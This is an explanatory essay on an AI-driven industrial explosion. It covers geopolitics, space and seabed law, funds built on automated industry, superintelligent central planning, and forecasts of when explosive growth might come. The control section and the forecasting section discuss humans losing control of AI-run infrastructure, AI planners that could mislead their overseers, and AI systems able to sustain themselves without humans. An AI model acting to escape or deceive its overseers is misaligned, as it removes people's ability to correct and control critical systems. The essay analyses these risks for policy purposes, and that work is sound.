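A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects secrets to be easier to keep once AI systems do all the research, since no human employees could leak them. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a head start of years could then outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked or embargoed it. But buyers could still learn about its technology by dismantling its robots, and a small nation would depend heavily on imports during its first few doublings.

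Davidson also considers a company that owns $1 trillion of factories and equipment and has nine months before competitors match its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company's capital would have to double every month to overtake it in time. He initially thought this unlikely, but now thinks it more plausible if AI has greatly improved itself by then.

The show notes for Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, suggest that having twice a rival's output could give a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Economies have recently taken roughly 30 years to double, and better technology provided much of that growth. An economy that doubled by copying its factories could make twice as many weapons, but they would not be 30 years more advanced.

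### Authoritarian states

Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to build advanced AI but win the industrial one. There is some historical support for this. In *Regimes and Industrialization*, Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen (2020) compared most countries over 200 years, using data on railway freight, energy consumption, iron and steel production, and manufacturing output. They concluded that industrialisation is one of the few areas in which autocracies may have a significant advantage.

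Gerring and colleagues give three reasons why autocracies might promote industry more than democracies do. Autocrats depend on small elites, whom they can reward with subsidies and cheap loans to industry. They worry more about wars and revolts, so they value steelworks and railways. They can also seize land and crush protests. Other research finds that autocracies save more, though not in every test. These differences would still matter to an automated industry, which would need savings and land even though it had no workers to repress.

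An advantage autocracies have in heavy industry does not necessarily extend to the whole economy. Freedom House's *When business meets autocracy* cites a study in which countries that became democratic had 20 per cent higher GDP after 25 years than they would have had under autocracy. That is a small advantage for democracy, of about 0.7 per cent a year.

China is the obvious current example. Business Recorder's *The robots are not waiting* (2026) reports that China installed nearly 290,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54 per cent of the world's total, against about 34,000 in the United States. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) describes Chinese firms as competitive or dominant in electric vehicles, clean energy and commercial drones. These figures cannot separate the effect of China's government from that of its enormous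 manufacturing sector, which would buy many robots under any government.

### Whether restraint could hold

Binder argues in AI Frontiers that regulation would slow an industrial explosion but almost certainly not stop it. If one American state banned the robots, builders would move to another. If the United States banned them, China would gain the larger industry. If both countries did, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology, and the temptation would never go away. Erdil and Besiroglu also think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but they list the strength of governments' response among the main open questions.

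Local limits often move construction elsewhere, but opposition can develop there as well. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their demand for power and land, and developers built many in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. Johor later began rejecting some applications too, partly to protect its water supply.

Nuclear power shows that countries can refuse a technology for decades while their neighbours use it. Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf, but voters narrowly decided in 1978 not to open it, and it has never run. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while neighbouring France still gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. High costs and long construction times also held reactors back, and neither country gave up much by refusing, since both had other ways to make electricity. By contrast, a country whose output stayed flat while that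 of initially equal rivals doubled every two years would have half their output after two years and about 3 per cent after ten.

Slowing down would cost much less than stopping. The table compares a country with an initially equal rival that grows at 0.4 per year.

| Country's growth rate | Its doubling time | Rival's lead after 5 years | Rival's lead after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 per year | 2.3 years | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
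| 0.2 per year | 3.5 years | 2.7 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.03 per year | 23 years | 6.4 times | 40 times |

Some governments might accept a rival with two or three times as much industry as their own, especially if they had nuclear weapons or strong allies. North Korea has survived next to a South Korean economy dozens of times larger than its own. Nobody knows whether nuclear weapons would deter a rival whose industry was 40 times as large and still doubling.

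An agreement among the main powers would reduce these disadvantages for all of them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today, partly because most governments signed a treaty and accepted inspections. Heavy industry would be easier to monitor than a weapons laboratory, because satellites can detect mines, power stations and their heat. A hidden industry a thousandth the size of a rival's would need ten doublings to catch up, which would give inspectors years to find it.

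Competition would probably defeat most local bans and make it very expensive for one country to stop alone, but a joint limit on the speed of growth looks feasible for as long as the main powers can control the supply of advanced chips. While those chips depend on ASML's machines, a few countries can cut off the supply to anyone who breaks the rules. Governments would have to agree on the limit early, because an embargo would not work against a country that already had a complete self-replicating industry and needed no imports.

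The present boom in data-centre construction is weak evidence of whether societies would choose such growth. Texas paused grid approvals for some data centres in August 2026, which shows that governments sometimes interrupt profitable construction. However, the pause did not ban building, and companies that generate their own power don't need a grid connection. Data centres also use less than 2 per cent of the world's electricity. Voters have not yet had to decide whether industry should double again when it already covers much of the land around them, nor have investors had to decide whether to keep building after their customers have everything they want.

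## Who would own and govern the new resources

A joint limit on the speed of growth would not determine who owned the mines, power stations and factories. National law already mostly determines that on land, but two of the largest untouched supplies of material, the deep seabed and everything beyond Earth, lie outside any country's territory.

### The law of space

Space law is based on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 100 countries have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. Article II forbids countries to appropriate the Moon or any other part of space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or "by any other means". The treaty also requires governments to authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space.

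The Outer Space Treaty doesn't mention mining, and lawyers disagree about whether miners may own what they dig up. Some compare space to the high seas, where no country owns the water but a fishing crew owns its catch. Article I supports this view, since it leaves space free for all states to use. Others reply that emptying a deposit amounts to appropriating it. Unlike fish stocks, ice taken from a lunar crater is also not replenished.

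The Moon Agreement of 1979 declares the Moon, the other bodies of the solar system and their resources the common heritage of mankind. It bars anyone from owning resources still in the ground. Its parties promise to set up an international system to govern mining and share the benefits fairly once mining is about to become feasible. Fewer than 20 countries belong, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

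Since 2015, American law has let citizens and companies own, use and sell what they extract in space, while disclaiming any sovereignty over the place it came from. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, which requires a government permit for each mission, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan followed. In 2020 NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from private companies, in one case for a dollar, mainly to set a precedent for such sales.

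The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, have spread this view to some 60 countries. Signatories agree that extraction does not in itself break Article II. They also accept temporary "safety zones" around a site, where other operators should coordinate with the first one to avoid interference. The accords are not legally binding, and China and Russia, which plan a lunar base of their own, have not signed. National laws also have limited reach over foreign operators. A Luxembourg court could protect a company's ice from a thief in Luxembourg, but it could not stop a Chinese company from digging in the same crater.

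### The seabed in late 2026

The deep seabed has stricter rules. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, agreed in 1982, made the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of humankind. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) explains that this means no state may claim any of it, mining must benefit humankind as a whole, and the proceeds must be shared fairly among all countries. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), which has more than 170 members, grants the contracts. It also has a commercial arm, the Enterprise, which could eventually mine on the members' behalf.

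The International Seabed Authority (ISA) has had rules for exploration since 2000, but its members are still negotiating the rules for commercial mining. By July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause until scientists knew more about the damage from mining. Some delegates also feared that mining would earn the ISA little money to share, while countries that mine the same metals on land would need compensation.

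The United States never joined the convention. A 1980 American law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to mine in international waters, as NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* sets out. President Trump ordered the agency to speed up licensing in April 2025, and since January 2026 a new rule has let companies apply for exploration and mining together. According to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied the day after the rule came out. It wants to mine 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, including areas that the company's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga are exploring under ISA contracts.

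Nobody had started commercial deep-sea mining by November 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026). The Metals Company expected a decision on its mining application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). That decision would only certify the application and open an environmental review (PJ Media, *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track*, 2026). But a NOAA official had promised a first mining permit within 12 months, Van Dyke reports in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*. NOAA had already certified the company's separate application to explore, and conservation groups were challenging that certification in court (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump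 Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

The ISA's secretary-general said in 2025 that mining without the ISA's approval would violate international law. Legal 500 says more cautiously that it "arguably" violates customary law, which binds even countries outside a treaty. In July 2026 the ISA's members reaffirmed that only the ISA may regulate such mining, but could not agree to ask an international tribunal for its opinion. The convention has not deterred the American government, but it may still deter some investors, because courts in its member countries could penalise companies that mine under American permits.

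### A factory that copies itself on the Moon

Existing rules assume that people launch equipment from Earth and that it stays roughly the same size. Suppose a company registered in Luxembourg launches a 100-tonne factory from Florida to the Moon, and the factory doubles its mass every year without imports, a rate no one has shown to be possible. After ten years it would weigh about 100,000 tonnes, of which only about a thousandth would have come from Earth.

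| Question | Closest rule in the Outer Space Treaty | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the new machines? | Being in space does not affect the ownership of launched objects, including those "constructed on a celestial body" (Article VIII) | Who first acquires a machine made from soil that nobody owns |
| Who pays if a robot wrecks a neighbour's equipment? | The states involved in a launch are liable for the object and its parts (Article VII) | Whether this covers a robot that nobody launched |
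| How much ground may the factory take? | No appropriation by use or occupation (Article II) | When a growing factory becomes an occupation |
| What can other countries do about it? | They may request consultations and visit the site (Articles IX and XII) | Who decides if the consultations fail |
| Who shares in the proceeds? | The use of space must benefit all countries (Article I) | How much each country gets, if anything |

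Growth makes the question about ground much more urgent. If the factory and its safety zone covered one square kilometre at first and doubled in area every year, they would cover all 38 million square kilometres of the Moon after about 25 years. A rival that arrived five years later and grew at the same rate would always hold a thirty-second as much ground. When the two ran out of room, the first company would hold 97 per cent of the Moon without having claimed sovereignty over any of it.

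The best sites would run out much sooner. The astronomer Martin Elvis and two colleagues pointed out in 2016 that the lunar peaks with almost constant sunlight cover only about one square kilometre in total. A single instrument that others must not disturb could give its owner something close to property rights over the peak it stands on.

Luxembourg would have to supervise all this or withdraw from the treaty. Withdrawal takes a year's notice, during which the factory would double once.

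Orbits raise similar problems. A UN agency, the International Telecommunication Union, coordinates radio frequencies and positions in the crowded geostationary orbit around Earth. No agency allocates orbits around the Sun, where a Dyson swarm would operate, and no rule determines how much sunlight one owner may block from reaching another's collectors.

### Early claims and lasting power

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that these gaps could determine who holds power for a very long time. Off-world industry could eventually dwarf industry on Earth, so a country or company that took off-world resources first could turn a brief technological lead into a permanent material advantage. It could dominate everyone else without fighting or even making anybody poorer. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which used better weapons to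 expand its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and still benefits from the land.

Lifting equipment out of Earth's gravity would be a smaller obstacle for latecomers to space than it sounds. Escaping Earth takes about 63 million joules (17 kilowatt-hours) per kilogram, and that much energy costs a few dollars. Launches are expensive because of the rockets, and a country with a large automated industry could build many of them. The first arrival's main advantage would be that its industry in space had already doubled more times.

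Claims to other stars could last even longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that less than a minute of the Sun's output could accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes, one for each galaxy within reach, to 99 per cent of the speed of light. They think settled star systems would be easier to defend than to attack, because of the distances and because a cloud of dust would destroy a ship arriving at that speed. If so, the first division of the stars could be permanent. This is the most speculative step in their argument, since they say they know of no standard study of the question.

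The Russian example is also weaker than it looks, because Russia has the largest territory of any country but produces only about 2 per cent of the world's output. Spain and Britain lost most of their empires, largely because the people in them wanted independence. But nobody lives on the Moon or the asteroids, and an owner could staff them with AI systems that never changed sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies of one loyal model.

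One proposal is for governments to start designing a legal framework for off-world property now, and to agree on it well before anyone can use that property. A clear ban on seizing resources for exclusive use would give other countries grounds to intervene while they still could. Another argument for acting early is that some bargains, such as agreements to share power, are possible only in advance. A country has good reason to accept a rule that protects the losers while it might still be one of them, but loses that reason once it has won.

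Early claims are often cheap because nobody knows what they will be worth. In November 2026 the United States leased the only bidder more than 31 million acres of its own seabed off American Samoa, an area almost the size of Greece, for $6 million. The lease allows exploration, but mining would need further approval.

### Are such rules premature or unenforceable?

Critics of early rules can cite the seabed mining rules in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which diplomats wrote before there was a seabed mining industry to study. The rules required companies to share their technology and limited production, and the United States and other industrial countries rejected them. Governments removed most of these provisions in 1994, and most of the other industrial countries then joined the convention, but the United States still did not. Early rules for lunar factories could be just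 as badly wrong. They might also favour whichever governments were strongest at the time, or discourage companies from finding out what is possible.

These arguments are stronger against detailed rules than against simple ones. Governments could limit the share of the Moon or of any scarce site that one owner may occupy, and agree to review the limit every few years, without knowing what the factories would make.

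Enforcement is a harder problem, since no authority polices space and a state can leave the Outer Space Treaty. Compliance has been good so far. No country has claimed territory on the Moon, and none is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit. But countries have had little to gain by breaking these promises. Seabed mining is a better test, because someone now expects to profit from bypassing the rules, and the rules are not restraining the United States.

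At first, other governments would have considerable leverage over an owner in space, because its launch sites, chip suppliers, customers and bank accounts would all be on Earth. That leverage would last only while the industry needed imports from Earth. Rule-makers who waited until the industry existed would know more about it, but would probably have less power over it.

### When income comes from machines

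Most people now live on their own wages or a relative's. If machines did all the work, nearly all income would go to the owners of machines, land and minerals. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that ownership of these assets is much more unequal than income. In the United States, the richest tenth of households hold about two-thirds of the wealth and the poorest half hold about 2.5 per cent.

Rich countries raise about half their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions, which come mostly from workers. This gives governments a practical reason to keep workers educated, healthy and reasonably content. That reason would weaken if governments drew their revenue from the profits of automated industry instead.

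Countries that depend on oil provide some evidence of what might follow. In 1995 the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner found that countries with large resource exports relative to their output had grown more slowly over the previous two decades, a pattern known as the resource curse. One explanation is that oil money raises wages and the exchange rate, which damages other industries. Another is that rulers with oil revenue do not need taxpayers' consent. In 2012 the political scientist Michael Ross calculated that oil states in the developing world were 50 per cent more likely than others to have autocratic governments.

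The evidence for the resource curse is disputed, and not every resource-rich country suffers from it. A country can depend heavily on resource exports because the rest of its economy has failed for other reasons. In 2008, Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte measured resources in the ground instead of dependence on exports and found no curse. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Other research suggests that resources do most harm where institutions are already weak.

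Norway is the best-known success in managing resource wealth. It taxes oil profits at 78 per cent and puts the state's oil income into a fund now worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 per Norwegian. The fund owns about 1.5 per cent of all shares in the world's listed companies. Norwegian governments aim to spend only the fund's expected real return, about 3 per cent a year, or over $10,000 per person.

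Alaska gives some of the money from its minerals directly to residents. Its constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties since 1976, and residents have received a yearly dividend since 1982. The constitution protects the savings but not the dividend, which depends on each year's politics. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld his right to do so. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025.

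A fund that owned part of an automated industry could work in much the same way, and its income need not run out as oil does. Suppose the industry grows at a continuous rate of 0.4 per year when its owners reinvest everything. A public fund owns 10 per cent of it and pays out a tenth of the fund's value each year, so the fund grows at a rate of 0.3. After ten years, citizens receive 20 times as much as at the start, but the fund's share of the industry has fallen to 4 per cent, leaving them with less than half their original influence.

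The comparison with Norway fails in other ways. Oil stays under the country that taxes it, whereas owners can move robots and data centres to wherever taxes are lowest. Factories in space would be outside any country's territory, and their owners could register them with whichever government asked for least, as shipowners do now. Norway also had a strong democracy before it found oil, and most of its adults still work and pay taxes. Nobody has tested whether voters could keep control of such a fund for generations if the state didn't need their work or taxes.

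Countries that own few machines would depend on their land and minerals, so they could suffer from the resource curse. Lightweight solar panels delivering 40 watts per square metre across half of a desert country the size of Chad would supply about 25 TW, more than the whole world uses now. Whether the country's people benefited would depend on who signed the leases and how early.

### Could a superintelligent planner run the economy?

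A public fund can own an industry without running it. A government could also let a superintelligent AI system direct its mines, grids and factories, which would revive an old dispute among economists about whether central planning can work.

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that if the state owned all the machines and raw materials, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no prices. A planner deciding whether to build a railway could not then tell whether the steel and labour would be worth more elsewhere.

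In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices. It would raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything left over. State-run factories would increase output until the cost of one more unit equalled its price. By 1967 he thought this slow trial and error was unnecessary, because a computer could solve the pricing equations in under a second.

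In a 1945 essay, Friedrich Hayek argued that the facts needed to allocate resources are scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows things about a particular place and moment that never reach a central office. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users buy less, though hardly any of them know why the price rose. He later added that competition also creates knowledge, because nobody knows which product or method is best until rivals have tried several.

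Lange was too optimistic about the calculation, but faster computers have strengthened his case. A general method for finding the best plan takes very roughly n^3.5 steps for n products. For the 12 million products often attributed to the Soviet economy, that is 6 × 10²⁴ steps, or ten weeks for a computer that performs 10¹⁸ a second. If the plan also had to distinguish a hundred combinations of place and date for each product, it would take ten million times as many steps. Real plans would be much easier to compute, because each product needs only a few inputs and an approximate answer would often do.

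Full automation would also weaken Hayek's argument that central planners can't gather local knowledge. A furnace operator's feel for the furnace is hard to write down, but an AI system running the furnace could send its data to the planner. Soviet managers hid spare capacity to protect their bonuses. An AI system would have no reason to mislead the planner unless its training or its owner gave it one.

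Other parts of Hayek's argument would still apply. A planner would still need experiments to discover which new methods work. People would still know things about their own wants they had never told anyone, and would have reason to exaggerate their needs if goods were free. If separate owners had equally clever AI systems, the planner would also have to predict competitors as capable as itself. Superintelligence would therefore weaken Hayek's argument more within a single automated industry than where many people or independent AI systems are involved.

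Electricity grids already combine central planning with markets. In much of the United States, a central computer takes offers from power stations every few minutes, works out the cheapest way to meet demand and calculates a price for each of thousands of locations. It does this very well, but only if the offers are honest. In 2000 and 2001, traders at Enron and other companies drove up Californian prices by misleading the grid operator.

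None of this determines what a plan is for. Suppose that a planner must divide 100 GW between homes, H, and new factories, F, and tries to maximise

w ln H + (1 − w) ln F

where w is the importance of homes. The best plan gives homes 100w GW. If w is 0.5 they get 50 GW, and if it is 0.1 they get 10. A computer can find the answer instantly for any w, but no measurement of the grid can reveal what w should be. Binder's planner has the same limitation: he fixed consumption at its present level before calculating the fastest route to growth.

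In a market, people's wants count according to what they can pay, so if a few owners received most of the income, the economy would mainly produce what they wanted. Elections give each voter equal weight but produce only rough instructions. An AI system could show voters what each choice would lead to, but its descriptions of the choices could easily influence the result.

### Keeping people in control

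The people who chose an AI system's goals would still need meters and inspectors that did not depend on the system to check whether it was pursuing them. In August 2003, alarm software failed at an Ohio electricity company, and its operators didn't realise for more than an hour that their grid was in trouble. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people.

Whoever governs AI-run mines and power grids would need to be able to take over from the AI. When hackers cut off about 225,000 Ukrainian electricity customers in December 2015, crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours, because the old manual switches were still there and staff knew how to use them. An automated mine or smelter might have no manual controls and no staff who could use them. Shutting everything down would be a poor substitute, since smelters and cities need constant power.

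People would find it hard to stay practised at running automated energy and resource systems. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that operators of automated plants lose their skills through lack of use, yet must step in when something unusual happens, which is when they need those skills most. Rapid growth would make this worse. If industry doubled every year, half of it would always be less than a year old, and by the time investigators finished a two-year inquiry, the system would be four times as large as when they started.

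People could also lose control by becoming dependent on AI, without any failure or rebellion. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how people might voluntarily hand over one function after another because AI did each one better, until they had little influence left. Competition would encourage this, since a company or country that insisted on human approval would be slower than one that did not.

Workers would also lose the power that striking gives them. In early 1974 a dispute with coal miners forced British industry onto a three-day week, and the government called an election over the dispute and lost. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell has argued that miners' ability to cut off a country's energy helped workers win democratic rights. Nobody could strike in a fully automated mine, so control would depend on laws, ownership and who could physically shut the machines down.

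Some safeguards would be affordable. Governments could divide the grid among independently built AI systems, keep reserve plants that people can run, hold regular drills and make every AI operator's authority expire unless elected officials renewed it. If these safeguards reduced output once by 5 per cent, an industry that doubled every year would recover the loss in about four weeks. If they lowered the growth rate by 5 per cent, a rival without them would be about 40 per cent larger after ten years, and the pressure to drop them would grow every year.

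## What forecasters expect, and the calendar each view implies

How soon governments would need such safeguards depends on when industry might start doubling every year or faster. Forecasters' dates for large physical changes differ by centuries. Many forecasters count from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people. AGI could arrive well before full automation, so a forecast for "five years after AGI" may describe a world in which people still do much of the building.

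### Forecasting crowds

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions on a public forecasting site. Most assume that AGI has not caused human extinction. *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024) is about the most extreme physical change. In November 2025, 46 forecasters put the chance at 0.3 per cent, down from the 1 per cent that Metaculus showed for 37 forecasters in December 2024.

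The same crowd expects energy use to rise quickly, but by much less than that. In November 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity’s energy consumption?* (2024) was 422,000 TWh a year, about 2.4 times present use. The 28 forecasters gave a 50 per cent chance that it would be between 243,000 and 967,000 TWh. If energy use kept growing at its recent pace until AGI arrived in late 2030, it would then have to grow by about 18 per cent a year to reach the median five years later.

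Forecasts for the economy are lower. In October 2026, 35 forecasters on Metaculus expected world GDP to be growing by 7.4 per cent a year five years after AGI, less than half as fast as energy use would have to grow. The two median forecasts are hard to reconcile, because energy use has historically grown more slowly than GDP. Another 28 forecasters expected the share of Americans with jobs to fall from roughly 60 per cent now to about 40 per cent at that point, which is still far from full automation.

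A longer-range question on Metaculus is *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130% of every prior year?* It applies Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth to energy instead of output. In December 2024 the median of 39 forecasters was 2082, with a one in four chance that the threshold would be crossed before the end of 2040.

### A thousandfold rise in energy use

Some AI researchers give much earlier dates. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 debate, Ege Erdil, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra used a thousandfold rise in energy consumption as a milestone for physical change. Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, gave a median date of 2031, while Erdil gave a median of 2177.

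Kokotajlo expected AGI in about 2027, superintelligence within a year of that, and a self-replicating robot economy within about three more years. He thought AI would gain the ability to do nearly all remote work, to overpower humanity and to do nearly all physical work within the same year. Replacing the workers would take longer, because the robots would still have to be built.

One reader put the chance of a thousandfold rise within 10 to 20 years below 0.1 per cent, because energy use had never doubled in much less than 20 years and a power plant takes five to ten years to build. Another replied that nobody expected anything like today's industry to manage it, and that the worry was about a faster-growing economy designed by superintelligent systems. Kokotajlo's forecast of a thousandfold rise in four years is demanding even for an automated industry. It requires a doubling about every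 five months, which is near the fast end of Binder's central range of four to eight months and leaves no time for a slow first doubling.

It would also take industry beyond what Earth can comfortably support. A thousand times present energy use is 20 PW. That is over three times the land limit for today's solar panels, and releasing that much new heat on Earth could start a runaway greenhouse effect. A forecast of 2031 therefore nearly implies that, by then, either most industry will be in space or the planet will be in serious trouble.

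### From superhuman research to self-sufficient machines

Epoch AI quotes Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, as expecting a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" within a year or two. That would speed up the calendar further. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI could improve that quickly once it automates AI research, but is less sure that enough brilliant workers could then invent such machines in a couple of years.

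Inventing a machine is also different from having an industry that can make it. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed a milestone for the industry, reached when AI systems could keep themselves running and increase their numbers even if every human died. They would need to control mines, power plants, chip factories and robots, which together would form a self-replicating industry that also makes its own AI chips. She thought AI systems could plausibly reach this milestone within five to ten years.

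In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI will be able to do without humans. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of happening in the next 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never happening. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person to the hundred million or more robots required. If humanoid production doubled every year from its 2025 level of 16,000, it would take almost 13 years to reach 100 million a year, which supports his estimate.

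Lee also thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because automating chip production is profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks self-copying machines based on biology might arrive before enough robots do, in which case robot production would be a poor guide.

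Cotra gives a rough order of events on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She expects AI to be barely able to do AI research without people within a couple of years, and to contribute more than human researchers a couple of years after that. Within another year, human researchers would only get in the way. She expects the production of chips, power and robots to follow, mainly by using AI in enough places and manufacturing enough machines for it to control. She and Lee disagree about how long that manufacturing will take.

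### The robot economy in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo and four co-authors in April 2025, describes a similar sequence in more detail. In its "race" ending, robot factories spread across land and large parts of the ocean by 2030. By 2035, satellites made from planetary material form rings around the Sun, which would count as a Dyson swarm under construction. Kokotajlo, in a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, described superintelligent AI creating a robot economy within months by converting car factories, much as governments converted factories in wartime.

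In November 2025 the co-authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. In 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The change in his forecast came partly from new measurements of how long a software task AI can complete. Those measurements are almost no help in predicting how quickly a car factory could start making useful robots.

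### Economists on rapid AI progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in each group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5 per cent a year. Economists gave a 14 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their current cost and reliability, and robots can work in any home or factory. Even in that scenario, the economists' median forecast for growth in 2050 was only 3.5 per cent a year, a rate that doubles GDP in about 20 years.

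According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, the economists' 80 per cent range for growth in the rapid scenario was wide, at 1 to 7 per cent. As reasons to doubt faster growth, they cited the decades that businesses took to benefit from electricity and computers, the time needed to build power plants and chip factories, and the fact that no developed economy had sustained double-digit growth. Some respondents who expected the fastest growth doubted that GDP would still be a useful measure, because it was unclear whether industry in space would count as American.

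Karger and colleagues told respondents that the rapid scenario, which sounds close to full automation, described what AI could do, and that regulation or habit might delay its use. The economists expected 55 per cent of American adults to still be working or looking for work in 2050. Their forecast therefore applies more to a society that adopts capable machines slowly than to one in which robots build most of the factories. The survey also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do, and less because they disagreed about when it would arrive, so faster progress in AI would not by itself settle the disagreement.

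### Trends that put Type I centuries away

Jiang and his fellow physicists estimate that humanity will reach Kardashev Type I in 2371, a date they regard as optimistic but achievable. Centauri Dreams explains that they treated fossil fuels, nuclear power and renewables separately, limiting each according to its history and expected climate policy, rather than simply extending past growth. In their model, energy growth slows and could even reverse for a time as countries change fuels, especially in the 2030s.

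Simple extrapolation gives similar dates. Reaching Type I would take about 270 years if energy use grows at 2.3 per cent a year, the rate Murphy used, and about 440 years at the past decade's rate of 1.4 per cent. All these projections assume that people will keep building power stations at roughly the same pace as in the past. Centauri Dreams mentions runaway AI only as one of the disasters that could set civilisation back. The projections are reasonable if full automation never comes, but they are not evidence of what would happen after it.

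### How far to trust the numbers

In February 2025, the 19 volunteers who had answered the energy question gave a one in four chance that energy use would exceed 1.65 million TWh, over nine times the present level. After nine more people answered, the same one in four threshold fell to 967,000 TWh, though the median hardly moved. The median of such a small forecast is therefore more dependable than its extremes, such as the 0.3 per cent chance of a Dyson swarm.

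Other crowds give very different answers. In April 2025, *Will there be a Dyson Sphere around the Sun before 2110?*, a play-money market, listed a 4 per cent chance of a Dyson sphere by 2040 and 9 per cent by 2050. A companion question, *Will there be a Dyson Sphere around the Sun before 2070?*, requires a structure able to capture at least 1 per cent of the Sun's output, which is far harder than starting construction. Traders have little reason to correct a price when they would wait decades for a reward in play money.

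Larger crowds can be inconsistent too. In October 2026, about 1,800 forecasters on Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI in September 2027, and 357 expected superintelligence to follow 28 months later. Together, those forecasts put superintelligence in January 2030, yet about 1,900 forecasters expected the first fully general AI ten months after that, in November 2030. Adding medians from different groups is crude, but superintelligence should not arrive before general AI.

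Many of these forecasts may never be scored. The Dyson swarm question closes at the start of 2036, so AGI would have to arrive by the end of 2030 for the five years to pass in time. Based on the crowd's own dates for AGI, the chance of that is only about half. Bets don't solve the problem either. When a reader offered to bet Kokotajlo €10,000 on energy use in 2027, Kokotajlo replied that they both expected about the same figure for that year, and that money would be worth much less to him after AGI.

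The participants in *AI Timelines* have a short track record. Cotra later wrote that AI had improved at software tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she expected. She had also expected it to be reliably booking flights and restaurants by then, but it was not. She underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve but overestimated how fast people would use them, and physical industry depends on both.

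### A calendar that starts at full automation

Counting years from full automation removes the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. The table shows how long total energy use would take to reach three levels, starting from 20 TW, in three cases:

- **Ordinary growth:** energy use doubles every 35 years, as if full automation made no difference.
- **Yearly doubling:** the first doubling takes four years, about what Binder's model gives with half-year construction delays, and each later one takes a year.
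- **Four-week doubling:** engineers spend five years developing a new kind of solar industry. It starts at 1 GW and doubles every four weeks, while the existing energy supply stays the same.

| Case | 2 times (40 TW) | 50 times (1 PW) | 1,000 times (20 PW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 35 years | 200 years | 350 years |
| Yearly doubling | 4 years | 8.6 years | 13 years |
| Four-week doubling | 6.1 years | 6.5 years | 6.9 years |
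| **Waste heat, if all the power adds new heat on Earth** | Under 0.1 °C of warming | **Limit begins: about 1.5 °C** | **Possible runaway greenhouse** |

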